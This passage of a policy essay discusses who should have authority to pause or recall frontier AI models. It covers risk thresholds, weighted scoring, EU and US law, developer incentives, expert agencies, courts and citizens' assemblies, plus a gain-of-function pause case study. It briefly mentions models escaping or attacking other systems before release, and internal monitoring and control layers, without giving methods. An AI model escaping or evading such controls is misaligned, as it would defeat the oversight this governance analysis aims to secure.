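When expert estimates run from 0.1 to 10 percent, tripling the weight on imposed harm changes the answer only for estimates between 0.2 and 0.6 percent, so the developer should spend her time finding out why the experts disagree. When all the estimates fall between 0.3 and 0.5 percent, the answer depends on the weight. Further tests are then unlikely to help, and she needs to know how the public regards imposed harm. Wide disagreement may be more common for the largest dangers, given how much expert estimates of AI catastrophe vary. Close agreement is more likely for familiar harms such as fraud, where there are records to narrow the estimate.

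The share of risk that a pause removes matters as much as the probability of disaster, but gets less attention. If a competitor is about to release a similar model, or the developer has no plan to fix the fault, a pause might remove only 5 percent of the risk. The break-even probability then rises to 6 percent.

### Three ways of combining estimates and values

An official with a risk estimate and some evidence of public values still has to put them together. She could do so in one of three ways:

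- The public, or its representatives, sets a limit, and experts test whether the system meets it.
- Experts score each option on several criteria, the public decides how much each criterion should count, and the official adds up the weighted scores.
- Experts and members of the public discuss the evidence, the values and the options together, and revise each in the light of the others.

The formula is a simple kind of weighted scoring in which every criterion is measured in money. Officials can also use points instead of money. Suppose safety counts for 50 percent, benefits for 30 and fairness for 20. A release that scores 40, 100 and 30 out of 100 on these criteria gets 56 points, and a pause that scores 90, 20 and 60 gets 63. If safety and benefits each count for 40 percent instead, the release scores higher, by 62 to 56. Publishing the weights lets critics see that the result depends on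 them, which is an advantage over an official's unexplained judgement.

Weighted scoring becomes unreliable when it multiplies tiny probabilities by vast harms. If someone values the harm of human extinction at $6 quintillion, the formula justifies the $3 billion pause at a probability of one in a billion. No evidence could distinguish that probability from one in a trillion. The formula would also justify the opposite decision if there were an equally speculative chance that the pause itself would cause extinction by delaying a defence against some future plague.

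A limit avoids multiplying such numbers, but someone still has to show that a system meets it. HSE's criterion, a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 people, averages one death per century. Scaled in proportion to the death of 8 billion people, it would allow a chance of 1 in 800 billion per year, and no developer could show that its system met that limit. HSE warned that the criterion might not be valid even for a burst dam or a stadium crush. A capability threshold with a wide safety margin is more practical here, provided that officials admit they can't calculate the remaining risk.

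In a deliberation, members can ask what evidence supports a tiny probability and refuse to act on a possibility with no evidence behind it. But a vivid description can frighten them into ignoring the probability. Organisers could reduce this problem by presenting the same risk in several ways and checking whether members' answers change.

Rights are hardest to protect with weighted scores, because a good score on one criterion can compensate for a bad one on another. With the original weights, a release that scored zero for fairness would still outscore the pause if it scored 70 for safety and 100 for benefits. Adding up harm has a similar effect, because the total is the same whether one person bears it all or many people share it.

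A limit can give everyone a minimum of protection that no benefit to others overrides. HSE considers this the strength of what it calls an equity-based criterion. Some protections are absolute, such as the British ban on employing anyone under 18 in certain work with lead, which a public consultation supported. But a limit of 1 in 10,000 still allows others to impose a smaller risk on people without their consent, and an average can hide a much larger risk to a few. In deliberation, participants can identify rights that officials have missed, but a majority may also be willing to give up a minority's rights. Any right that may not be traded away therefore has to be settled before discussion of a particular model starts.

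The main weakness of a simple limit is that experts can check whether a model exceeds it without considering the people who must wait for the model's benefits. Britain addresses this by comparing costs and benefits when a risk falls below the upper limit, but benefits hardly count once a risk exceeds it.

Weighted scoring includes delay directly, but the result depends on how consistently people apply the weights. Suppose the pause in the invented example would also delay a medical tool, and 2,000 patients would die as a result. At $10 million per life, C rises from $3 billion to $23 billion. If the harm from the disaster counts three times because it is imposed, the break-even probability is about 1.5 percent. But the patients did not choose the pause either. If their deaths also count three times, C becomes $63 billion and the break-even probability is 4.2 percent, close to the 4.6 percent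 that applies without weights.

Deliberation is the best way to find such an inconsistency, because a patient can point it out and the members can then change the weights. The organisers should also appoint somebody to speak for the people a pause would save, since nobody can identify those people in advance.

These arrangements work better together. A citizens' assembly and a legislature could decide in advance which rights are absolute, what the upper limit on risk is, and how heavily to count imposed harm, including harm from delay. Experts could then translate the limit into capability thresholds and use the formula for models that stay below them. When a developer finds a fault, its staff would still have to estimate p, r and the losses from pausing, but they wouldn't have to guess how much risk the public will accept.

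## Who may decide

Even when a legislature has set a limit on risk, someone needs the authority to order a developer to stop, and being right about the danger does not confer it. The philosopher David Estlund argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that an expert may know best and still have no right to be obeyed. For example, a doctor who correctly tells a patient to stop smoking can't confiscate his cigarettes. There may be more reason to intervene when his smoke reaches other people, but the doctor would still need legal authority to do so.

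### The law in December 2026

| Authority | Existing power | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine one that refuses | Yes, on the EU market |
| California (SB 53) | Requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | No express power |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Sets similar duties from 1 January 2027 | No express power |
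| Illinois (SB 315) | Requires transparency about safety | No express power |
| US president | Can use older powers, such as export controls | Sometimes |

The Commission's power comes from Article 93 of the EU's AI Act. Its staff can evaluate a model, sometimes after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. Where "necessary and appropriate", it can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company for ignoring one, by up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 does not mention stopping a training run, and a developer could comply with a withdrawal request by leaving the European market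 and continuing to operate elsewhere.

The American state laws mainly require developers to disclose what they are doing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who supported all three, calls them transparency laws in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A company can face a penalty for breaking them, but it may still release a model after publishing an alarming test result.

California's debate about a "kill switch" goes back to 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to have, before training began, a way to shut them down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it selected models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. Even if developers build a kill switch, a regulator also needs the legal authority to order its use.

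### The developer

A developer can pause its own training run or withdraw its own model without asking anyone's permission. Its staff see the test results first, and if a model starts attacking other computers at night, an engineer with the right access can stop it within minutes, faster than any outside body could.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves the decision with developers. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes a one-page agreement with four layers of control:

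- internal controls that monitor a model during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the agreement does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, and the companies are to develop the standards among themselves. None of the accord's four layers requires a company to pause or recall anything. The signatories accepted that governments might later turn the measures into law. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign.

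A developer that profits from continuing is badly placed to judge whether to stop, even if everyone who works there is honest. In the invented example used earlier, a $3 billion pause halves the chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and is worthwhile if that chance is above 0.6 percent. Suppose the company is worth $100 billion. Its shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so for them the harm is at most $100 billion, and the break-even probability becomes:

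3 billion ÷ (0.5 × 100 billion) = 6 percent

If the chance of disaster is between 0.6 and 6 percent, pausing benefits society but hurts the shareholders, so a manager acting for the shareholders would release the model. Managers may also care about other people, but then the public's safety depends on who runs the company.

In 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told CBS that nobody had elected him or OpenAI's Sam Altman, and that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making decisions about AI, according to tportal's *Amodei proziva Big Tech, LeCun optužuje za manipulaciju*. In September 2026 he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and make the risks of AI worse.

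Altman has been more willing to say how much risk others should bear. He told an interviewer that "some bad things happening" was worth accepting for what AI offers and for people's agency. Mackenzie Austin objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026) that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. The remark is less extreme than it sounds, because Britain's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year also accepts some deaths for the sake of electricity, as does any limit above zero. But HSE published its limits for others to examine and left Parliament to weigh the risks against the benefits, while Altman's company could act on his view without asking the people who would be harmed.

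Outside evaluators could make a developer's judgement more trustworthy. Amodei wants them to work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Dave Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the government requires banks to accept supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators without that support to be outmatched, or to end up applying for much better-paid jobs at the companies they are checking. According to the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, companies have so far given evaluators incomplete access, holding some things back to protect their intellectual property.

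OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also been setting up a joint safety body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They say they modelled it on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin replies that FINRA works because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and the AI body has no such overseer. Without one, a company that disliked a ruling could probably leave.

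Even a sincere pause is hard for outsiders to verify. When Anthropic delayed training its next model, its own documents were the only evidence of the original and new dates, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complained. The company also decides when it has done enough to resume.

### An expert agency

In June 2026 Amodei proposed regulating AI models much as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research, which could worsen the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of its accompanying proposal, says this power would go beyond existing US law. The power would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies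 that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion developing it. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

Amodei went further on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined a law with five elements:

- **Risk assessment**, covering training and internal use as well as release.
- **Mandatory testing and audits**, by government agencies or outsiders they license.
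- **Embedded evaluators**, with access like an employee's.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using an advanced new model to improve future ones, and an agency could extend the wait.
- **Pacing.** Regulators could block a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes the essay as saying that the last element would cover "the training or deployment" of models. The June proposal was about release. Power over training matters because a model can escape or attack other systems before its release, and because a company that has already paid for a training run will press harder for approval. Power over training is also more intrusive, since officials would have to judge a model that doesn't fully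 exist yet.

Arguments for leaving such decisions to experts usually rest on speed, secrecy and competence. Speed is a strong argument in an emergency, because an agency can order a pause overnight, while a parliament may need months to pass a law and an assembly months to deliberate. But an agency can act that quickly only if legislators have already given it the power, and the need for a quick decision does not justify letting it stand for a year. A law could let an agency impose a pause that expires after 30 days unless a politically accountable body renews it.

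Testers have reason to keep some details secret, because publishing exactly how a model helped them design a pathogen may help someone make it. But officials can tell the public that a model raises a certain danger, and by roughly how much, without explaining the method. People can then openly debate whether to bear that danger in return for faster drug research. If an assembly needs the secret details, a few of its members could have security clearance to see them, much as courts already hear classified evidence in closed sessions.

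Competence matters most for the risk estimate. When a model fails to do something dangerous in a test, few citizens can tell whether it is harmless or the testers gave it the wrong tools. But an agency can estimate a risk well and still tolerate too much of it, as the FAA did after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency thought the risk tolerable for a few more months, so it warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the deaths to 346, and the FAA grounded the aircraft only after most other countries had done so.

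The FAA had also delegated much of its safety work to Boeing's own employees, which is a warning for AI, where most of the specialists work for the companies. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of trying to capture its regulators by spreading fear, according to Reed Albergotti's *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025). Albergotti thought the company's leaders were sincere, but a rule proposed sincerely to protect the public can still suit the company that proposed it. Exempting small companies, as Anthropic's June proposal does, makes new rules less likely to keep out competitors, but it doesn't stop the largest developers from influencing the tests that they all have to pass.

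Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, has the opposite worry, that the agency would be too strong. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI and says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. The complaint is unfair to Amodei's June essay, which asked for limits on that power and protection against political favouritism. But it does show that a law would need to make officials name the danger, publish as much of their evidence as is safe, and treat two companies with similar models alike.

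### Elected governments

Most people whom a dangerous model could harm never agreed to the risk, and they can't avoid it by refusing to use AI. A patient who has never spoken to a chatbot can still miss an operation because a model helped criminals shut down a hospital. She therefore has a claim to a say in the decision, but giving every person a veto would let one objector block a cure that millions want. The people waiting for that cure didn't choose their risk either. Elections are the usual way to give both groups a say. An elected government can also do things that a safety agency cannot, such as paying hospitals to replace a recalled model.

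US presidents already have some power over AI models through laws written for other purposes. In *AI #173*, thezvi describes how the White House used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Government can also discourage a pause. Austin writes that in September Trump threatened AI companies with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development. Companies that agree to slow down together also risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors. The accord seems to endorse their meetings about safety standards, but it doesn't legally exempt them, so they still depend on the administration's goodwill.

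Austin wants AI governance to be representative, transparent and accountable, and the events of that autumn fell short of this in several ways. Executives and officials negotiated in private. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, had been investigating the industry for weeks before its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, disclosed this the morning after he attended the signing. Days later Trump appointed him to a new "Super Intelligence Force" that manages the government's relations with the same companies. Ferguson might handle both jobs fairly, but a company under investigation would find it hard to refuse him a favour.

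Austin also cites a poll in which 63 percent of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) notes that Trump rejected strict rules, arguing that China could catch up. Rejecting a pause that most people favour doesn't by itself make an elected leader's decision illegitimate. Voters choose a president for his whole programme, and few of them rank AI among their main concerns. The poll also combined AI with data centres, so some of the 63 percent may mainly have objected to the data centres. In 1774 Edmund Burke told his voters in Bristol that a representative owes them his judgement as well as his effort, and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. His case also shows the limits of this freedom, since he gave up the seat in 1780 when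 it had become clear that he would lose it.

A leader who overrides public opinion, including by imposing an unpopular pause, therefore owes people an explanation and a fair chance to remove him. The decision loses legitimacy if he hides the risk estimates, acts without legal authority, or punishes companies for warning the public. In another of Austin's polls, 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. Congress has a weaker excuse than the president for ignoring this result, because the question at least mentioned a cost and the voluntary accord does not guarantee such standards. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January 2027, so legislators may take up the question again, though voters probably chose them mostly for other reasons.

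### Courts

Judges can order a company to stop doing something unlawful or to pay for harm, and they can overturn an official's decision. They have to hear both sides and give reasons, and in many countries they are hard to dismiss. This makes them useful to a developer that believes an agency has singled it out, and to a citizen who believes the agency has ignored the law.

Courts are less suited to deciding whether an unprecedented risk is acceptable. Plaintiffs have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop them from developing AI, according to a headline from Actualno. In a US federal court, plaintiffs generally have to show that they face a concrete and imminent injury, which is difficult when the danger is uncertain and everyone shares it. The Supreme Court did allow Massachusetts to sue the federal government over climate change in 2007, though, partly because the state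 was losing its own coastline. But even plaintiffs who are allowed to sue must show that the company has broken a law, and no federal law sets a maximum risk for AI models.

Courts have occasionally set a threshold themselves. In a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, the US Supreme Court overturned a strict workplace limit because the responsible agency had not first shown that the existing risk was significant. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, while a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol fumes might well be. He left the agency to decide where to draw the line within that millionfold range. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, accused his colleagues of substituting their own views on regulation for those of Congress. An AI agency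 could lose a similar case if its statute did not specify how much evidence the agency needed before ordering a pause.

Courts can also influence developers without ordering them to stop, by making them pay for the harm they cause. Amodei wants companies to remain liable even when they have complied with safety rules, and thezvi agrees but adds that liability is not enough on its own. Even a perfectly functioning court could collect at most $100 billion from a $100 billion company that caused a $1 trillion disaster. Liability therefore works well only when a company can afford to pay for the harm, and the main reason for wanting a power to pause is to prevent harms too large for that.

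### A citizens' assembly

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, want ordinary people to decide how fast AI should advance. They proposed a global citizens' assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, a Noema magazine essay published on 23 September 2026.

Assemblies have no legal power to stop a model. They have influence only when a government or company agrees to act on their advice, as Taiwan's government did in 2024. About 450 citizens chosen by lot discussed fraudulent online advertisements, and within a few months Taiwan had a law making platforms responsible for checking advertisers' identities. A few months is quick for a law, but it is much too slow for an emergency pause.

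Defenders say that assemblies combine the main advantages of experts and elections. Members have time to study the evidence, and they don't need donors or votes. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), Landemore argued that a large and varied group can reason better than a few very able people, because its members make different mistakes. The older Condorcet jury theorem illustrates how numbers can help. If 101 people judge independently, and each has a 55 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right about 84 percent of the time. If each person's chance is only 45 percent, that figure falls to about 16 percent.

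Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that each member of an assembly is more likely than not to be right and that members judge independently. On a technical question, such as whether a model can help make a pathogen, members without good evidence could easily be wrong more often than right. They also hear the same witnesses, so they don't judge independently. The theorem doesn't apply to how much risk is acceptable, because no test could confirm an answer. An assembly has an advantage on that question because its members resemble the people who would bear the risk and have heard from those a pause would harm.

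Cristina Lafont, a philosopher who supports public deliberation, objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) to letting assemblies make binding decisions. Everyone who was not selected would have to obey people they did not choose and cannot remove. After months of study, the members may also think quite differently from the population they came from, so resembling it at the start is not enough. Her objection is much weaker against an assembly that only advises. A legislature could be required to vote on the assembly's proposals within a fixed time and to explain any refusal, leaving the final decision with people voters can remove.

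Public opinion can't settle in advance which institution should make the final decision. Kevin Frazier, introducing an interview with Tang in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026), notes that demand for regulation has surged while who should regulate remains unsettled, and that polls show only broadly what people think about that question. A citizens' assembly could examine it too, including whether assemblies should have any power.

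### What one country's public may decide for others

Even a perfectly democratic American decision would exclude about 96 percent of the people whom a global AI catastrophe could harm. If Americans paused a model that would have helped find a malaria drug, most of the people harmed by the delay would also live in other countries.

International law gives some guidance on harm that crosses borders. In the 1930s, fumes from a Canadian smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal ruled in 1941 that no country may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. By analogy, Americans may not simply vote to expose Kenyans to a deadly risk. But the farmers could point to damaged crops, and nobody has comparable evidence of an AI catastrophe that has not happened. Applied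 strictly, the tribunal's standard would protect other countries only after the harm had begun.

The duty to provide a benefit is usually weaker than the duty not to cause harm. A country that pauses an unreleased model takes nothing foreigners already had, even if they would have gained from the model. Someone who judges decisions only by their total consequences will reject this distinction. It also becomes less clear once hospitals abroad depend on the model, so a government should at least consult the countries where people use a system before recalling it.

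A global assembly could include people from outside the United States, who make up 96 percent of the world's population. In 2021 the organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change chose 100 places by a lottery weighted by population, and local groups then recruited candidates in each place. If a 100-member assembly on AI matched the world's population, about 18 members would come from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, but neither government would have to follow the assembly's decision. Some members would come from countries where criticising the government is dangerous, so it would be hard to know whether they were speaking freely.

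Rivalry between states is the main argument against one country pausing alone. Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and people elsewhere would have even less say over that. He also says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day wait, the longest he proposes, would use up a quarter to half of that lead if it delayed all American progress once. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since companies could still release the new model and use older ones for research, but it could grow if the wait applied to one model after another. Amodei would try to protect the lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

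This argument applies to a pause by one or a few countries. thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant countries. If he would, the remaining task is to negotiate and verify an agreement. If he would still refuse, he must think the benefits justify the remaining risk, and the people who would bear that risk have as good a claim to judge it as he does.

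## Explaining, reviewing and ending the measure

Anyone who orders a pause has to justify it to the people who lose out from it, often before it is clear whether the danger was real. A decision record is a public document that sets out what the decision-maker believed and why. Those people can use it to check and dispute the reasoning, and later officials can use it to determine when the measure should end.

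### What the record should contain

| Item | Reason to include it | What tends to happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The risk estimate, with its range | Readers can see how much the evidence supports | A later test contradicts the single figure, and people dismiss the whole assessment |
| The value judgements, stated as such | Critics can dispute the weights without disputing the science | Opponents attack the test results because they have nothing else to attack |
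| Dissenting views | Readers learn which doubts the decision-maker knew about and why she rejected them | The dissent leaks and looks like a cover-up |
| The people consulted | Readers can spot who is missing | Officials mistake the views of organised groups for everyone's |
| The people who bear the cost | Officials can compensate or exempt them | A few patients or firms suffer a loss that nobody weighed |
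| The review date | Somebody has to look again even if nobody complains | The measure outlives the evidence for it |
| The restart condition | The developer knows what to fix | The pause ends when the pressure is strong enough, or never |
| The route of appeal | Somebody else can correct a mistake about a single case | People caught by mistake have to wait, or find a friendly politician |

The restart condition is the hardest item to write. Suppose a regulator pauses a model after it completes a dangerous laboratory task in 14 of 200 trials, a success rate of 7 percent with a plausible range of 4 to 11 percent. If she writes that the developer may resume "when the model is safe", she can refuse indefinitely or give in to pressure from the company. She could instead require the repaired model to fail all of 300 new trials designed by outside testers. That result would show with 95 percent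 confidence that the success rate on such tasks was below 1 percent. She would also have to limit repeat attempts, because a model with a true rate of 1 percent would pass by luck about once in 20 tries. The trials can't establish that 1 percent is low enough, so she would have to justify that threshold separately.

A pause with only a restart condition can go on indefinitely if the regulator never runs the test. An expiry date prevents this, but on its own it lets the developer wait 90 days and release the model with the fault still in it. The regulator can use both, so that the pause ends on a fixed date unless she publishes evidence that the model still fails.

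### The gain-of-function pause

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some gain-of-function experiments, which were among the most dangerous in biology, while it worked out a policy for them. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it is harmless, but some experiments make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. Scientists do these experiments to learn which natural viruses might start a pandemic, and critics fear that a virus made this way could escape and start one.

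In January 2012, two teams that had made a deadly bird flu spread through the air between ferrets had already agreed with their colleagues to pause such work. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, recounts how three of the leading researchers later called for a restart because the conditions "have been met in some countries". The signatories ended the pause in early 2013, so those who wanted to resume the work had judged for themselves whether they could.

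A run of accidents in the summer of 2014 triggered the government's pause. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes the possible exposure of dozens of government laboratory workers to anthrax, the discovery of six vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured storeroom, and the accidental shipment of a dangerous flu virus. None of these incidents involved gain-of-function experiments, but they showed that mistakes happen even in the best-equipped laboratories.

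Scientists disagreed about what followed from this. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) had already appealed to the Nuremberg Code, which permits experiments that endanger life only if the benefits are large enough and safer methods cannot achieve them. Hundreds of scientists signed a statement asking for a proper risk assessment first, while hundreds signed a rival statement expressing confidence in existing safety standards.

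The order from the U.S. Government (2014) already contained several items that belong in a good record. It covered new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air between mammals. It let the head of an agency exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. It also stated on the first day that the pause would end with the adoption of a new policy after a "robust and broad deliberative process".

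That restart condition was clear, but only the government could meet it, so a laboratory could not restart its work by becoming safer. The order also had no expiry date, which left the government under less pressure to act quickly.

### The analysis, the ethics paper and the vote

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB, 2015) reports that the National Institutes of Health, which funded most of this research, commissioned one study of its risks and benefits and another of its ethics. The contractor Gryphon Scientific spent eight months on the first. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) divides that study into the risk of accidents, the risk of deliberate misuse, and the benefits. Casagrande's team compared modified viruses with natural ones to estimate how much risk the modification added, an estimate that helps a funder choose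 between experiments.

In his ethics paper *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), the philosopher Michael Selgelid proposed eight principles, including a fair distribution of risks and benefits. He also wanted decisions to reflect the public's values, the weight people give to each and their attitude to risk, with evidence for all three. He treated the principles as scales on which an experiment could do better or worse. This is more realistic than pass-or-fail tests, but it gives a reviewer little help with an experiment that falls in the middle.

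The advisory board preferred to set conditions. NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016) records a unanimous vote that May for extra review of the small share of experiments likely to produce a virus both highly transmissible and highly virulent. A proposal would have to meet eight requirements, including scientific evidence that such a virus could arise naturally, the lack of a safer method that could answer the same question equally well, and benefits to society that justified the risks. The board accepted that some studies should never take place, but it declined to list any. It also gave no figure for acceptable risk, so future reviewers would have to judge that case by case.

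The White House issued guidance based on this advice in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, adopted its own framework that December. The framework ended the pause only for HHS. Epstein, who had coordinated the policy inside the government, points out that no other department wrote an equivalent, so the pause stayed in force for the others. He also notes that the White House wanted projects to satisfy every principle, whereas HHS promised to "consider" them, which seems to let a reviewer trade one off against another.

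### Who was left out

The 2014 order provided for consultation with the "life sciences community". The board also met in public, talked to people from other countries and accepted comments from anyone, so outsiders could contribute if they knew about the process. But only eight people commented at the final meeting, and three of them worked for the contractor that had written the risk analysis. One speaker, George Rudy, who sat on a community committee that follows the high-security laboratories in Frederick, Maryland, asked the board to encourage state and local health officials to take part.

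Epstein's account of the process lists two symposia, the risk analysis, the board's own study and public comments, but no survey or citizens' assembly. The board therefore seems to have voted without the evidence about public values that Selgelid had asked for. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, the biologist David Relman raised the issue of how risks and benefits are distributed globally at the first symposium. People in poorer countries with few hospital beds would probably suffer most in a pandemic, but they had no vote on the American board.

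The process also served some scientists badly. Ryan Ritterson of Gryphon told the board that many researchers had stopped work because they did not know whether the pause applied to them, and he asked for a contact who could tell them. Undark reports that the pause halted all of virologist Andrew Pekosz's laboratory work on ordinary seasonal flu, although he wasn't proposing to create a new virus. A quick appeal could have released such projects within weeks. The board's chairman, Samuel Stanley, worried that the uncertainty had discouraged young researchers from entering the field.

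### Disputes after the pause

An anonymous committee reviewed proposals under the 2017 framework. One scientist told Undark that their team applied in February 2022 for money to study mutations in a weakened Covid-19 virus. NIH's experts liked the proposal but sent it to the committee, which had no template for the documents it wanted. The committee rejected the proposal in July 2024, partly because the review had taken so long that the results might no longer be useful. This is only the scientist's account, and HHS did not discuss the details.

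HHS reviewed only four proposals in seven years. Yet in a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition, or most of the research was not being reviewed. Reports on how reviewers had classified borderline cases would have helped show which was true.

The definition caused a more public quarrel in 2021, when Senator Rand Paul insisted at a Senate hearing that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute responsible, insisted that it had not. NIH had decided that a grant for coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell outside the pause, but it set a precise rule requiring the researchers to stop and report back if a modified virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original.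 Epstein traces the argument to the term itself, which Paul used for any research that made a virus more harmful and Fauci used for research that required the special review. An early public explanation of NIH's decision might have made that misunderstanding less likely, though it couldn't have settled where Covid-19 came from.

The government wrote a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. It kept most of the old requirements but dropped the one Epstein considers most important, that the new pathogen must be a credible source of a future pandemic. He finds the removal hard to explain and fears people will suspect that some agency wanted to do experiments the requirement had blocked. A one-sentence explanation would have been enough to confirm or remove that suspicion.

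The 2024 policy did not take effect as planned on 6 May 2025. President Trump ordered a replacement the day before, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains. The White House missed its September deadline for the replacement. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told *Reason* (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

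The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for seven kinds of dangerous experiment and sends borderline proposals to an independent body. It improves on the 2017 system by requiring the body to name its members, report on its recommendations every year and aim to finish each review within 90 days, and by requiring the White House to review the whole policy at least every four years. But it gives no estimate of the banned research's benefits or risks to support its claim that the benefits do not outweigh the risks, and it provides no route of appeal.

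The new US policy on high-risk pathogen research also keeps an earlier suspension in force until agencies have issued guidance and set up the reviews. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) reports that the suspension affects 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed risky experiments, welcomed the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. Marc Lipsitch, another advocate of tighter control, thought its implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

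### Whether candour costs trust

Officials may leave the range and the drawbacks out of a record for fear that people will stop believing them if they admit doubt. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), with five experiments and 5,780 participants. Some participants read a figure on a subject such as unemployment or immigration, while others read the same figure with a numerical range or a remark that it could be higher or lower. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but it reduced their trust in the figure and its source only slightly, and mostly when it was expressed in words. Officials therefore risk less trust by giving a range, such as "between 4 and 11 percent", than by writing that "some uncertainty remains".

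These were mostly familiar kinds of statistics. An estimated probability of AI catastrophe that ranges from 1 to 50 percent might damage trust more, because readers could reasonably wonder whether the experts know anything.

Admitting drawbacks has a clearer downside. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021), Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues showed more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a Covid-19 vaccine. Openly mentioning negative features made fewer people willing to take the vaccine but increased trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

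An agency that admits the evidence for a pause is thin may therefore lose some support for that pause but gain trust it will need for the next one. This is an inference, because neither experiment was about restricting a technology. People who bear a risk also have a right to know how uncertain it is, even if telling them makes the agency less popular.

### Whether a fair procedure makes people accept the result

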